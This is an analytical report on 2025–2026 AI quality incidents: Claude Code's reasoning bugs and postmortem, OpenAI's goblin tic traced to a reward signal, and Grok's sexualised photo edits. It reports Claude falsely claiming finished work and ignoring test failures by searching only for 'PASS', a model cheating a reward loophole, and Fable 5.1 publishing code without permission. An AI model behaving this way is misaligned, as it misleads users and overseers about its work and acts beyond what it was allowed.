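The second fault was a bug that repeatedly erased Claude's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. On 26 March, engineers tried to cut the cost of resuming sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because the cached text would be gone by then, the software was meant to clear the old reasoning once before processing the conversation again.

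Instead, the software cleared Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of an action, even the reasoning for the current task disappeared. Claude continued without a record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Because the text kept changing, the cache also stopped working. Anthropic believes this explains why other users complained that they were reaching their usage limits too fast, which had looked like a separate problem.

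The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left for an hour and then resumed, so a test lasting a few minutes would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal version. The other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff could miss it even when they tried the public version. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

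The third fault was in the system prompt. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line telling it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit most final answers to 100 words. A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file. The company had tested the line for several weeks and seen no decline in the evaluations it ran.

During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the length limits for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line that set those limits on 20 April. When a company runs many evaluations, one will often show a small drop by chance, so the agreement between the two models is better evidence than the size of the drop.

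Drops of this size are hard to detect. If a model normally completes 80% of its coding tasks, a tester would need nearly 3,000 separate tasks for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces that number, but a few hundred will often be too few. Anthropic also found that the line lowered performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it in an older prompt might have shown a smaller drop.

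InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who had blamed several of Claude Code's instructions, including one to be "short and concise", for making Claude skip checks of its source material. InfoQ reports that the user's workaround improved the output, and presents this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. One person's before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence than an ablation, but it shows that an outsider could come close to identifying the part of the system at fault.

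Anthropic had started looking into complaints in early March, and again found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Its growth made this harder. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April. With so many new customers, the number of complaints would have gone up even if Claude had stayed the same. Anthropic would have needed to know whether complaints per user had risen, and whether the new users were doing harder work.

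After the postmortem, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt and to release changes gradually if they might make Claude less capable.

### Laurenzo's 6,852 sessions

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed the most detailed user report on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem. She posted it on GitHub, where Anthropic takes reports about Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her conclusion that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She wrote that it ignored instructions and claimed to have finished work that it hadn't.

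The evidence was an analysis of logs that Claude Code had saved on the computer of her colleague Ben Vanik, who published the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 itself produced the analysis, which covered 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning.

The main finding concerned how many files Claude read for each edit it made. A careful programmer looks at the surrounding code before changing a line, and Claude had increasingly stopped doing so:

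| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file Claude had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

This was better evidence than most complaints about a model's intelligence because the logs recorded each time Claude opened or changed a file, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was lazy. Vanik's interruptions of Claude also rose from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls in the first period to 5.9 in the third.

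Other figures were weaker evidence. Vanik had written a small program that caught Claude using phrases such as "should I continue?" and made it keep working. The analysis counts 173 catches after 8 March and none before. But he had built the program in response to the decline and added each phrase after a specific incident, so there may be no earlier catches only because the program wasn't running. The total is also unreliable, because the counts by type of phrase add up to 149 and the counts by day add up to 176.

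The percentages imply that Claude made only about 1,200 edits in the first period, which served as the baseline, compared with about 15,000 in the third. They also imply roughly 16,000 tool calls in those first two weeks, but the analysis counts only 1,498 requests to Anthropic's servers in all of February. That would be more than ten tool calls per request, compared with fewer than two in March. At least one of the February counts is probably incomplete, so the claim that requests rose eightyfold by March is doubtful.

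Vanik had also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he expanded to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. More sessions meant less attention for each, and the new projects may have required different work. These changes could explain part of the decline in March, but they can't easily explain the fall in February, when the weekly ratio had already dropped from 6.3 to about 3.

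A change of model might explain that earlier fall. Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in early February, inside the baseline period, and may behave differently from the model before it. The analysis doesn't break down its results by model, so readers cannot tell whether the fall came from a fault in Claude Code or a difference between the two models.

### Hidden reasoning

Laurenzo attributed the decline to a reduction in Claude's reasoning, and linked that reduction to an update that had stopped the reasoning from appearing in the logs. Between 5 and 12 March, the share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5% to 100%. The share passed 50% on 8 March, the day users had separately reported the decline.

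Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, answered on 6 April and copied his reply to the forum Hacker News, where he writes as bcherny. He said that the update changed only what users could see, and that Claude was still reasoning as before. The reasoning would be missing from the saved logs, and Claude might not have detected that it still existed when analysing them.

Cherny was very probably right that hiding the reasoning had not shortened it, and the analysis itself contains evidence for this. Each block of reasoning carried a coded signature whose length closely tracked that of the text, with a correlation of 0.971 in the 7,146 cases where both were available, so Vanik could estimate the reasoning's length even after the text was hidden. The median was about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all the reasoning was still visible, and about 600 after Anthropic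 had hidden it all.

But his objection did not apply to most of the complaint. By the same estimate, the reasoning had already shrunk by 67% in late February, from about 2,200 characters to 720, when every block was still visible in the logs. The number of files Claude read before an edit comes from its actions, which the update did not hide.

Cherny pointed to two changes that could have had an effect on the February decline. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6, a change he dated to 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason about each step. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort setting to a level he described as a good balance for most users, and he suggested that people who wanted more reasoning raise it. The lower default came in March, so it could not have caused a decline in February.

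### Five transcripts

Several users replied that they had already set effort to high. One wrote that Claude still rushed to finish. Cherny asked users to submit examples through the `/bug` command so that his team could see whether there was a fault or the behaviour was "within variance". A user called JamesSwift posted the IDs of five conversations.

Cherny read all five the same day and gave a different explanation from his first. Anthropic's records confirmed that the user had been on high effort for every request, so the new default had not caused the problem. Claude had invented several details in these conversations, including the version number of a payment service's API and a list of software packages. The turns where it invented details had "zero reasoning emitted", while those with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving too little reasoning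 to some steps, and said his team was investigating.

These five transcripts were more useful for identifying a cause than thousands of session files had been. With the user's permission, Cherny could compare each answer with Anthropic's record of its settings and reasoning, which Laurenzo and Vanik couldn't see. Cherny also compared turns within the same user's conversations, so differences in skill or type of project could not explain the results.

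The sample was still small, and JamesSwift had picked conversations that went wrong. Cherny did not report how often Claude had answered correctly without reasoning, which it probably does for many simple steps. Without that number, nobody could tell how much skipping the reasoning raised the risk of an error.

As a temporary fix, he told users how to switch off adaptive thinking. One user said this made "a huge amount of difference". JamesSwift tried it but soon posted three more bad conversations. Vanik, writing in the same discussion as noxa, said he had already switched off adaptive thinking and set effort to the maximum, and the problem had persisted. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, also described Claude Code as "extremely sloppy" at maximum effort, according to Nolan.

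### The diagnosis and the postmortem

Anthropic's postmortem confirmed that users had good reason to complain, but it explains surprisingly little of what Laurenzo had measured. Her data ended on 1 April, and most of the decline in it had happened before Anthropic made any of the three changes it blamed:

| Possible cause | When it applied in 2026 | Anthropic's position | Fit with the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
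| Adaptive thinking | From 9 February | Suspected by Cherny, absent from the postmortem | Began a week before a fall from 5.2 to 2.8 files read per edit |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Confirmed and reversed | Began after most of the fall |
| Hidden reasoning | From 5 March | Rejected as a cause | Began after most of the fall |
| Erased reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Confirmed and fixed | Overlaps only the last week |
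| Length limits | 16 to 20 April | Confirmed and removed | Began after the logs end |

The number of files read per edit fell by 4.6 between the first period and the third, and 3.8 of that drop came between the first and the second. The second period included a few days of the lower default effort, but the weekly ratio had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February.

The lower default could have contributed to the rest of the decline in March, since it took effect just before 8 March, which the analysis treats as the turning point. But if Vanik was already using maximum effort by then, the new default would not have applied to him. Anthropic also began hiding the reasoning that week, and someone who could see only that the reasoning had vanished and the work had got worse would naturally connect the two.

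The two sides' dates also differ in smaller ways. Cherny dated the change in effort to 3 March, while the postmortem gives 4 March, possibly because of time zones or a gradual release. The internal name of the update that hid the reasoning contains the date 12 February, close to the start of the decline, but the logs show that the update reached Vanik only in March.

Anthropic confirmed the broader claim that less reasoning, or lost reasoning, made Claude Code worse at complex work, but rejected the claim that hiding the reasoning was responsible. It did not explain the February decline, and it has not said what its investigation of adaptive thinking found. That decline might have come from adaptive thinking, the new model's habits, a change in Vanik's projects, or some mixture of these. Anthropic could test the first two by giving the same tasks to the old and new models with adaptive thinking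 on and off.

Willison drew a more favourable conclusion in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026). He wrote that two months of complaints had been "grounded in real problems", and that the models themselves were not to blame. His view of the models fits the three confirmed faults, which were all in Claude Code and its settings. The evidence for the February decline does not fully support it, because adaptive thinking leaves a decision about reasoning to the model.

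### The suspicion of rationing

Many users believed that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that people were posting side-by-side answers and benchmark scores to show that Claude had been "nerfed", and that some thought the company was diverting capacity to Mythos, a more powerful model not yet released to the public. Anthropic denied that a shortage of computing power or Mythos had caused the change in effort.

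Vanik made the most specific accusation, that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers and had hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. The analysis offered some evidence based on the time of day. Before 8 March, the longest hourly median signature was 2.6 times the length of the shortest. Afterwards it was 8.8 times the length, which the analysis cited as a sign of rationing.

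That jump depends on two early-morning hours with only 13 and 50 blocks of reasoning. Without them, the ratio is again about 2.6, and there is no longer evidence of a change. The analysis includes the caveat that its data did not clearly support advice to work at quieter times. Reasoning was shorter outside American working hours than during them, the opposite of what most users had suspected.

However, Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It had also tightened usage limits at those hours.

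In the postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. That was accurate about the model itself, since the weights had not changed. But when Anthropic reduced the default effort, it knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence in exchange for speed and for letting customers do more within their usage limits. Customers would hardly have been able to tell this reduced reasoning from a change to the model.

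### "Gaslit"

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's replies than about the faults. According to Nolan, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some of the changes for their benefit, and finally acknowledged the three faults. Several people said they had been "gaslit". Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, wrote that the situation makes you "start questioning the quality of your own work".

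Anthropic's handling of Laurenzo's complaint made this worse. The company closed it on GitHub after Cherny's first reply. When Cherny reported the missing reasoning on Hacker News about five hours later, users asked why the complaint was still closed if there might be a fault after all. One pointed out that most customers would never see a comment on that forum. Another defended Cherny, saying that new evidence had arrived since his first reply and the cause was still uncertain.

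vibecodehq.pages.dev's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives an account of a further exchange. Someone asked Cherny whether it was true that he knew of no internal changes that could have caused the decline, beyond those he had described, and he answered "Confirmed". If that account is right, he was sincere but mistaken. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning had been active since 26 March, and his colleagues had not yet found it.

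Much of what Anthropic told users was true. The API was unaffected, the update only hid the reasoning, and the company had announced the lower effort in its changelog and in the program itself. But Anthropic was responding to particular theories about the cause, while users who had lost days of work wanted to know whether it believed that Claude Code had got worse. A correct rebuttal of their theory sounded to them like a denial of the problem.

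Some figures that circulated in support of the users were poor evidence. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but Nolan does not explain how the team combined defects, security problems and completed tasks into one number. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. The older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, so those tests show almost no decline.

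Anthropic thanked the people who had used the `/feedback` command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online", and said that they had ultimately enabled it to find and fix the faults. It reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. Kennedy was glad that the company was addressing the problem, but told Nolan that "a month to get this out is crummy". Another customer appreciated the postmortem but did not believe that Anthropic had fixed everything. Users made new complaints about Claude later in the year.

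## Goblins in ChatGPT's answers, 2025–2026

While Claude Code's users were arguing with Anthropic about how far the tool had declined, OpenAI was dealing with ChatGPT's frequent use of goblins and gremlins as metaphors in answers about legal problems, software and many other subjects. The fault was minor, and anyone could count its occurrences. OpenAI traced it to a single reward signal and published figures from several stages of the investigation. The company had also blamed a reward signal for the flattery in the GPT-4o update, but had not published such figures in that case.

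### A word on a list of habits

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company responded by checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

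Users had complained about the model's tone, which is a matter of judgment, and a researcher at the company suggested which words to count. The result is more convincing because the researcher named the words before anyone had counted them. In a vocabulary of many thousands of words, some will always be growing more common, and a company that searches for the biggest increases can easily mistake a passing fashion for a fault.

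OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. A rise of 175% means that a word appears 2.75 times as often as before, but it doesn't show how common the word was to begin with. If one answer in 100,000 had contained the word "goblin" (an invented figure), fewer than three in 100,000 would contain it after the rise. Bogdanovici points out in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI never published the absolute rates.

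The habit predates GPT-5.1. In *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the blogger Ace Linguist searched their own chat history and found that "gremlin" first appeared in November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" in March 2025. The blogger had noticed the words but did not realise that they were a fault, because they had assumed that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to sound like a user of Tumblr, a social network where people jokingly call themselves goblins.

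### From a personality to a reward signal

The complaints became much more specific with GPT-5.4, in early 2026. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 quoted three uses of "goblin" from four messages, including "hiding exclusions like little goblins". pants2 said that over half of conversations contained one of the words, linked to Reddit threads with the same complaint, and suggested that readers search their own histories. Another user reported seeing "goblin" or "gremlin" about once an hour.

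OpenAI had also noticed the increase, and this time it investigated where the words were coming from. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which adds instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality were to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

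OpenAI argued that if the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins would have been spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the uneven spread could have other causes. The playful prompt alone might have produced the goblins, or people who choose a nerdy assistant might talk more about fantasy games.

The change between versions counts against both explanations. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 shown in OpenAI's charts. Mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. Nerdy users' interest in fantasy games is unlikely to have grown fortyfold between the two versions. An unchanged prompt could not explain the rise by itself, though OpenAI does not say whether it edited the prompt between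 versions.

OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to adopt a personality. It used Codex, its programming tool, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

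Both answers in each comparison came from the same task, so a surplus of questions about fantasy games could not produce this result. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with the signal favouring the creatures in 16. If the signal were equally likely to favour or disfavour the creatures in each dataset, 16 or more out of 21 would occur about once in 75 audits. With more datasets, a share that high would be rarer still.

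The audit does not show that the signal rewarded the word itself. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI had set out to reward playfulness. The distinction makes little difference to the model's habits, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer, including words that happened to accompany the quality the developer wanted.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

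A third of the goblin mentions came from answers given without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins had risen from 1% to 5%, the share of other answers mentioning them might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05%.

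This makes it hard to argue that the prompt alone was responsible, but it is weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the spread, because something else in the training could have raised both rates. OpenAI could have tested this by training a copy of the model without the reward, but it reports no such experiment and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The figures from public use also fit this account less well than those from training. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about sixty times as much under Nerdy as under the default personality, far from the same proportion. OpenAI does not discuss the gap, but one comparison covers a training run and the other covers finished products, and later training may have suppressed the words in ordinary answers.

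Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the goblin case in small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained the models on answers that mentioned goblins, always with the same system prompt, then measured how often the models mentioned goblins with that prompt and with others. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the experiment reproduces only part of what OpenAI did.

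| Training | Goblins with the training prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt, then no further training | 40.2%* | 46.4% |
| A persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing default behaviour | 61.0% | 4.5% |

*Measured with the persona prompts used in the next two rows, each of which averages three prompts.

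A model that learned to mention goblins only under a persona prompt rarely mentioned them without that prompt. This was also true of the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, one of the prompts tested. But when the model had already learned the habit without any system prompt, further training under a persona raised the rate of goblin mentions outside that persona from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues propose that every model has a default persona underlying its others, and that a habit spreads when training changes this default persona.

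On this evidence, Nerdy training alone would not necessarily have put goblins into everyone's answers, but reinforcement learning may spread habits more readily. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model a prompt that described it as an expert programmer and rewarded it for solving programming problems, but a loophole let it pass without solving them. The model learned to cheat, and did so in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to.

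### How the habit entered later models

OpenAI's account includes a second way the habit could have spread. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training. If playful answers score well and some of them mention goblins, those answers get into the examples. Training on them makes the model more likely to mention goblins, so the next batch of examples contains more of them.

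A small preference is enough to drive this loop. Suppose an answer with a goblin is 1.5 times as likely as one without to become a training example, and each new model copies the mixture it was trained on. The odds of a goblin are then multiplied by 1.5 in every round, and after n rounds they are

starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

If each round multiplied goblin mentions by a hypothetical 1.5, six rounds would multiply them by more than 11, without anyone at OpenAI deciding that the model should mention goblins. OpenAI gives no figure for the strength of its own feedback loop.

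OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which could feed such a loop. It searched further and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which removed many of the goblins from GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy answers out of the comparison. The new model had picked up the habit in training, so retiring the personality could not remove it.

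Bogdanovici expects that a model trained not to mention goblins will develop another stylistic marker. The mentions of raccoons and pigeons give this some support, and filtering out particular words would do little to prevent a new marker. Removing the reward signal should help more, because training would no longer favor a replacement. OpenAI's account gives no counts from a model trained after both repairs.

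### The instruction in Codex

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the goblins. Because the model was already trained, OpenAI added an instruction never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were unambiguously relevant. Codex's instructions were public on GitHub with its code, and shortly after GPT-5.5's release the user arb8020 posted the line on X. Willison (2026) recorded it on 28 April. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line appeared twice.

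An instruction not to do something is only indirect evidence that a model does it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes a post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so GPT-5.5 would presumably mention goblins a lot without the line telling it not to. Others wondered whether the line was a joke or a bid for attention.

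Outsiders soon had better evidence. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" several times in a day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction against goblins, and later denied that the instruction was a marketing gimmick. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, plotted how much successive GPT models used creature words in its own traffic, and said the plot confirmed the habit. Arena had not added such an instruction, so its users saw GPT-5.5's answers without that fix.

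OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April, a day after the goblin line had drawn wide attention. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* presents the explanation as a response to the speculation. By then the company had known about the rise for months. It also published a command that starts Codex without the line, so users could see what the instruction did. Users could not run the same test on Grok on X, because xAI published the bot's prompts but gave them no control over it.

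One attempt to reproduce the habit shows how easily a careful outsider could misjudge its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, posted before OpenAI's explanation, describes an hour of tests on five GPT models, with ten answers from each model to each question. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 named a giraffe every time. With no system prompt, the models mentioned goblins in two of 50 answers when asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post concluded that the results were evidence against a fault in training from feedback, and leaned towards coding personas as the cause.

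The questions were about creatures, but users had complained about goblins in answers on other subjects. A model can overuse a creature as a metaphor without being especially likely to name it when asked for a creature. The samples were also too small to detect an occasional habit. If one ordinary answer in 100 contains a goblin, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. Tone probably mattered as well. A commenter who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour got goblins every other turn, while Ace Linguist, who always addressed Codex in an authoritative voice, never saw one in its answers.

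### What can be counted

Counting a word applies the same rule to every version of a model and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is too friendly or too left-wing. Software can count a word in millions of conversations without an employee reading any of them, which avoids the privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's search in 2025. Users can also count it by searching their own chat histories. As the frogs showed, someone still has to check how the word is used, but this takes only a moment when "goblin" appears in an answer about insurance.

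Counting how often a chatbot uses an expression does not reveal why it does so. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines another chatbot habit, emphatic self-correction of the form "not X but Y", which OpenAI's Codex instructions also discourage. The paper compares human writing with the writing of finished models, and acknowledges that this comparison cannot show which stage of training is responsible. To find that out, a researcher must compare the same model before and after the stage in question.

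*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two versions of Llama that Meta publishes, one trained on human feedback and one without that training. It identified words that the first version used considerably more, then found that people preferred texts containing many of those words. This is good evidence that human feedback is a source of overused words, but outsiders could not run the same comparison on GPT-5.4 because OpenAI does not publish its weights. They had guessed that the goblins came from human raters, a hidden watermark or too much training on code. Only OpenAI could compare the scores its reward signals had given.

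Flattery is harder at every stage of such a search. "Great question" is easy to count, but sycophancy need not involve praise. A political slant can lie in which facts an answer includes, so someone has to choose the questions and judge the replies, and critics can dispute both. Even a developer with full access to the training data may struggle to correct sycophancy. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), an experiment on adjusting what models learn from people's preferences, reports that increasingly strong corrections for general sycophancy only brought it back to roughly its level before preference training, while the model's accuracy on other tests began to fall. This was probably because the data contained too little clear signal of sycophancy to correct. Traits that stood out clearly in the data were much easier to strengthen or weaken.

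## Where user reports were not enough, 2025–2026

In most of the earlier episodes, users complained and the company eventually agreed with them. Those episodes are also the easiest to study, because a company that confirms a fault usually publishes dates and a cause, but looking only at them makes user reports seem more effective than they are. In January 2026, users proved that Grok was making sexualised versions of real people's photographs, yet xAI took about two weeks to announce that the Grok account on X would stop. Complaints about new Claude and Gemini models in September 2026 remain unconfirmed. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o were objecting to a deliberate decision. No user saw Claude send the police a false murder tip.

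### Grok's edits of real photographs

In late December 2025, X added a button that let users alter any picture on the site with Grok, including photographs that strangers had posted of themselves. People soon used Grok to make sexualised versions of women's photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often below the originals, and some showed children. By 2 January 2026, women who had found such images of themselves were complaining on X and to reporters. That day, French ministers reported the images to prosecutors, and India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to respond.

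The evidence was better than for almost any other complaint about a chatbot. Anyone could open the images on Grok's account, and the person in the photograph could see exactly what Grok had changed. Outsiders could also estimate how often Grok altered photographs this way, which they cannot do when a chatbot answers people in private.

Reuters counted 102 public requests for such edits in a ten-minute period on 2 January, and Grok fully complied with at least 21 of them. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates algorithms, examined about 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

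The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made the largest estimate. Using a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok's account posted between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

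Those estimates amount to about 65% and 41% of the images. Different definitions probably explain the gap, since the Times deliberately counted conservatively and included only women. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because a random sample of 20,000 gives a share of 65% to within about 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Even if the group classified every one correctly, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The group did not compare the images with the originals, so it could not tell how many were edits of real people's photographs made without their consent.

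Even by the lower estimate, the fault was very common. Google had paused its image feature within days when Gemini produced inaccurate images, but xAI did not do the same with Grok. It answered Reuters with the words "Legacy Media Lies". On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users. In a reply to a user, the Grok chatbot posted about "lapses in safeguards". Some news outlets reported this as an admission by the company, but Grok's statements about itself had already proved unreliable in 2025.

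xAI then restricted the feature in stages, while governments put pressure on the company:

| Date in January 2026 | Governments and regulators | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline | Only paying users can get images from Grok in replies on X |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
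| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
| 26 | The European Commission opens formal proceedings | |

The first restriction left other ways to make the images, including the editing button and Grok's separate app. The British prime minister's office called the restriction insulting to victims because it turned creating unlawful images into a paid service. With the second restriction, X also promised to block people from creating the images where they were illegal.

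Reuters tested Grok again after that announcement. Nine reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and told it that the people shown did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, a difference that could be chance. Grok's public account was producing fewer such images by then. xAI had therefore reduced the part of the problem that outsiders could count, but the chatbot still produced sexualised images in private.

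The timing suggests that legal pressure influenced xAI more than the complaints did. By 5 January, xAI had victims' accounts, public examples and at least one independent count. But it introduced its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and its second after two countries had blocked Grok and two regulators had opened investigations. Three American senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not publish its estimate until 22 January, so that figure cannot have influenced either decision. Engineers may have needed some of the two weeks to build a filter, but switching off a button would not have taken that long.

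The dispute was over whether xAI considered the edits a fault, so more proof would probably not have helped. The company's rules banned pornographic likenesses of real people, but Musk had responded with laughing emojis to bikini edits of famous people, including one of himself. On 14 January he wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok. Most of the complaints concerned images that were sexualised but not fully naked, which his denial did not address.

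The investigations continued after the restrictions. In February, Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into whether the companies had processed people's data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). In August, a woman sued xAI over abuse images made with the chatbot.

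### The complaints of August and September 2026

xAI responded much faster to a stranger and less harmful fault that summer. From 19 August 2026, users of Grok Lite reported answers made of unrelated words. One person who asked for a PDF got several paragraphs of them, including "planets can practical and often cheese". The next day, the company apologised for "a rare temporary generation glitch" and suggested starting a new chat.

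TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault, and some users said it continued after they refreshed the page. But anyone could see that the answers were wrong without a published standard or a comparison with an earlier version of the model. The apology committed the company to very little, since it gave no cause and no figure for "rare". The American Bazaar attributes the statement to the company without naming the account that posted it, so it is unclear whether a person or Grok wrote it.

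Complaints about the quality of a working model are much harder to settle. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash at about the same time. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected reactions from the forum Hacker News over the next two days. The user jorl17 wrote that Fable 5.1 acted without permission "All. The. Time.", for instance by publishing code changes still under discussion, and that it answered two yes-or-no questions with five paragraphs that addressed only one. jorl17 said this had happened on several projects and machines but allowed that they might be "having a bad day".

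Another user, ghoul2, complained about Anthropic's Claude Opus model and thought the decline had begun with version 4.8. Claude would run software tests and search the output for the word "PASS", so it missed four failures. It kept doing this despite instructions not to.

Both complaints describe actions that Claude's logs would record. ghoul2 could count how often each version of Opus searched test results only for successes, much as Laurenzo and Vanik had counted the files Claude read before each edit. jorl17 planned to go back to Fable 5 "while I can", and running the same tasks on both versions would have allowed a fair comparison. Without such counts, the posts are good evidence that Claude did these things, but not that it did them more often than before. The complaints that Gemini's answers were "out-dated" and "wrong" are even harder to test.

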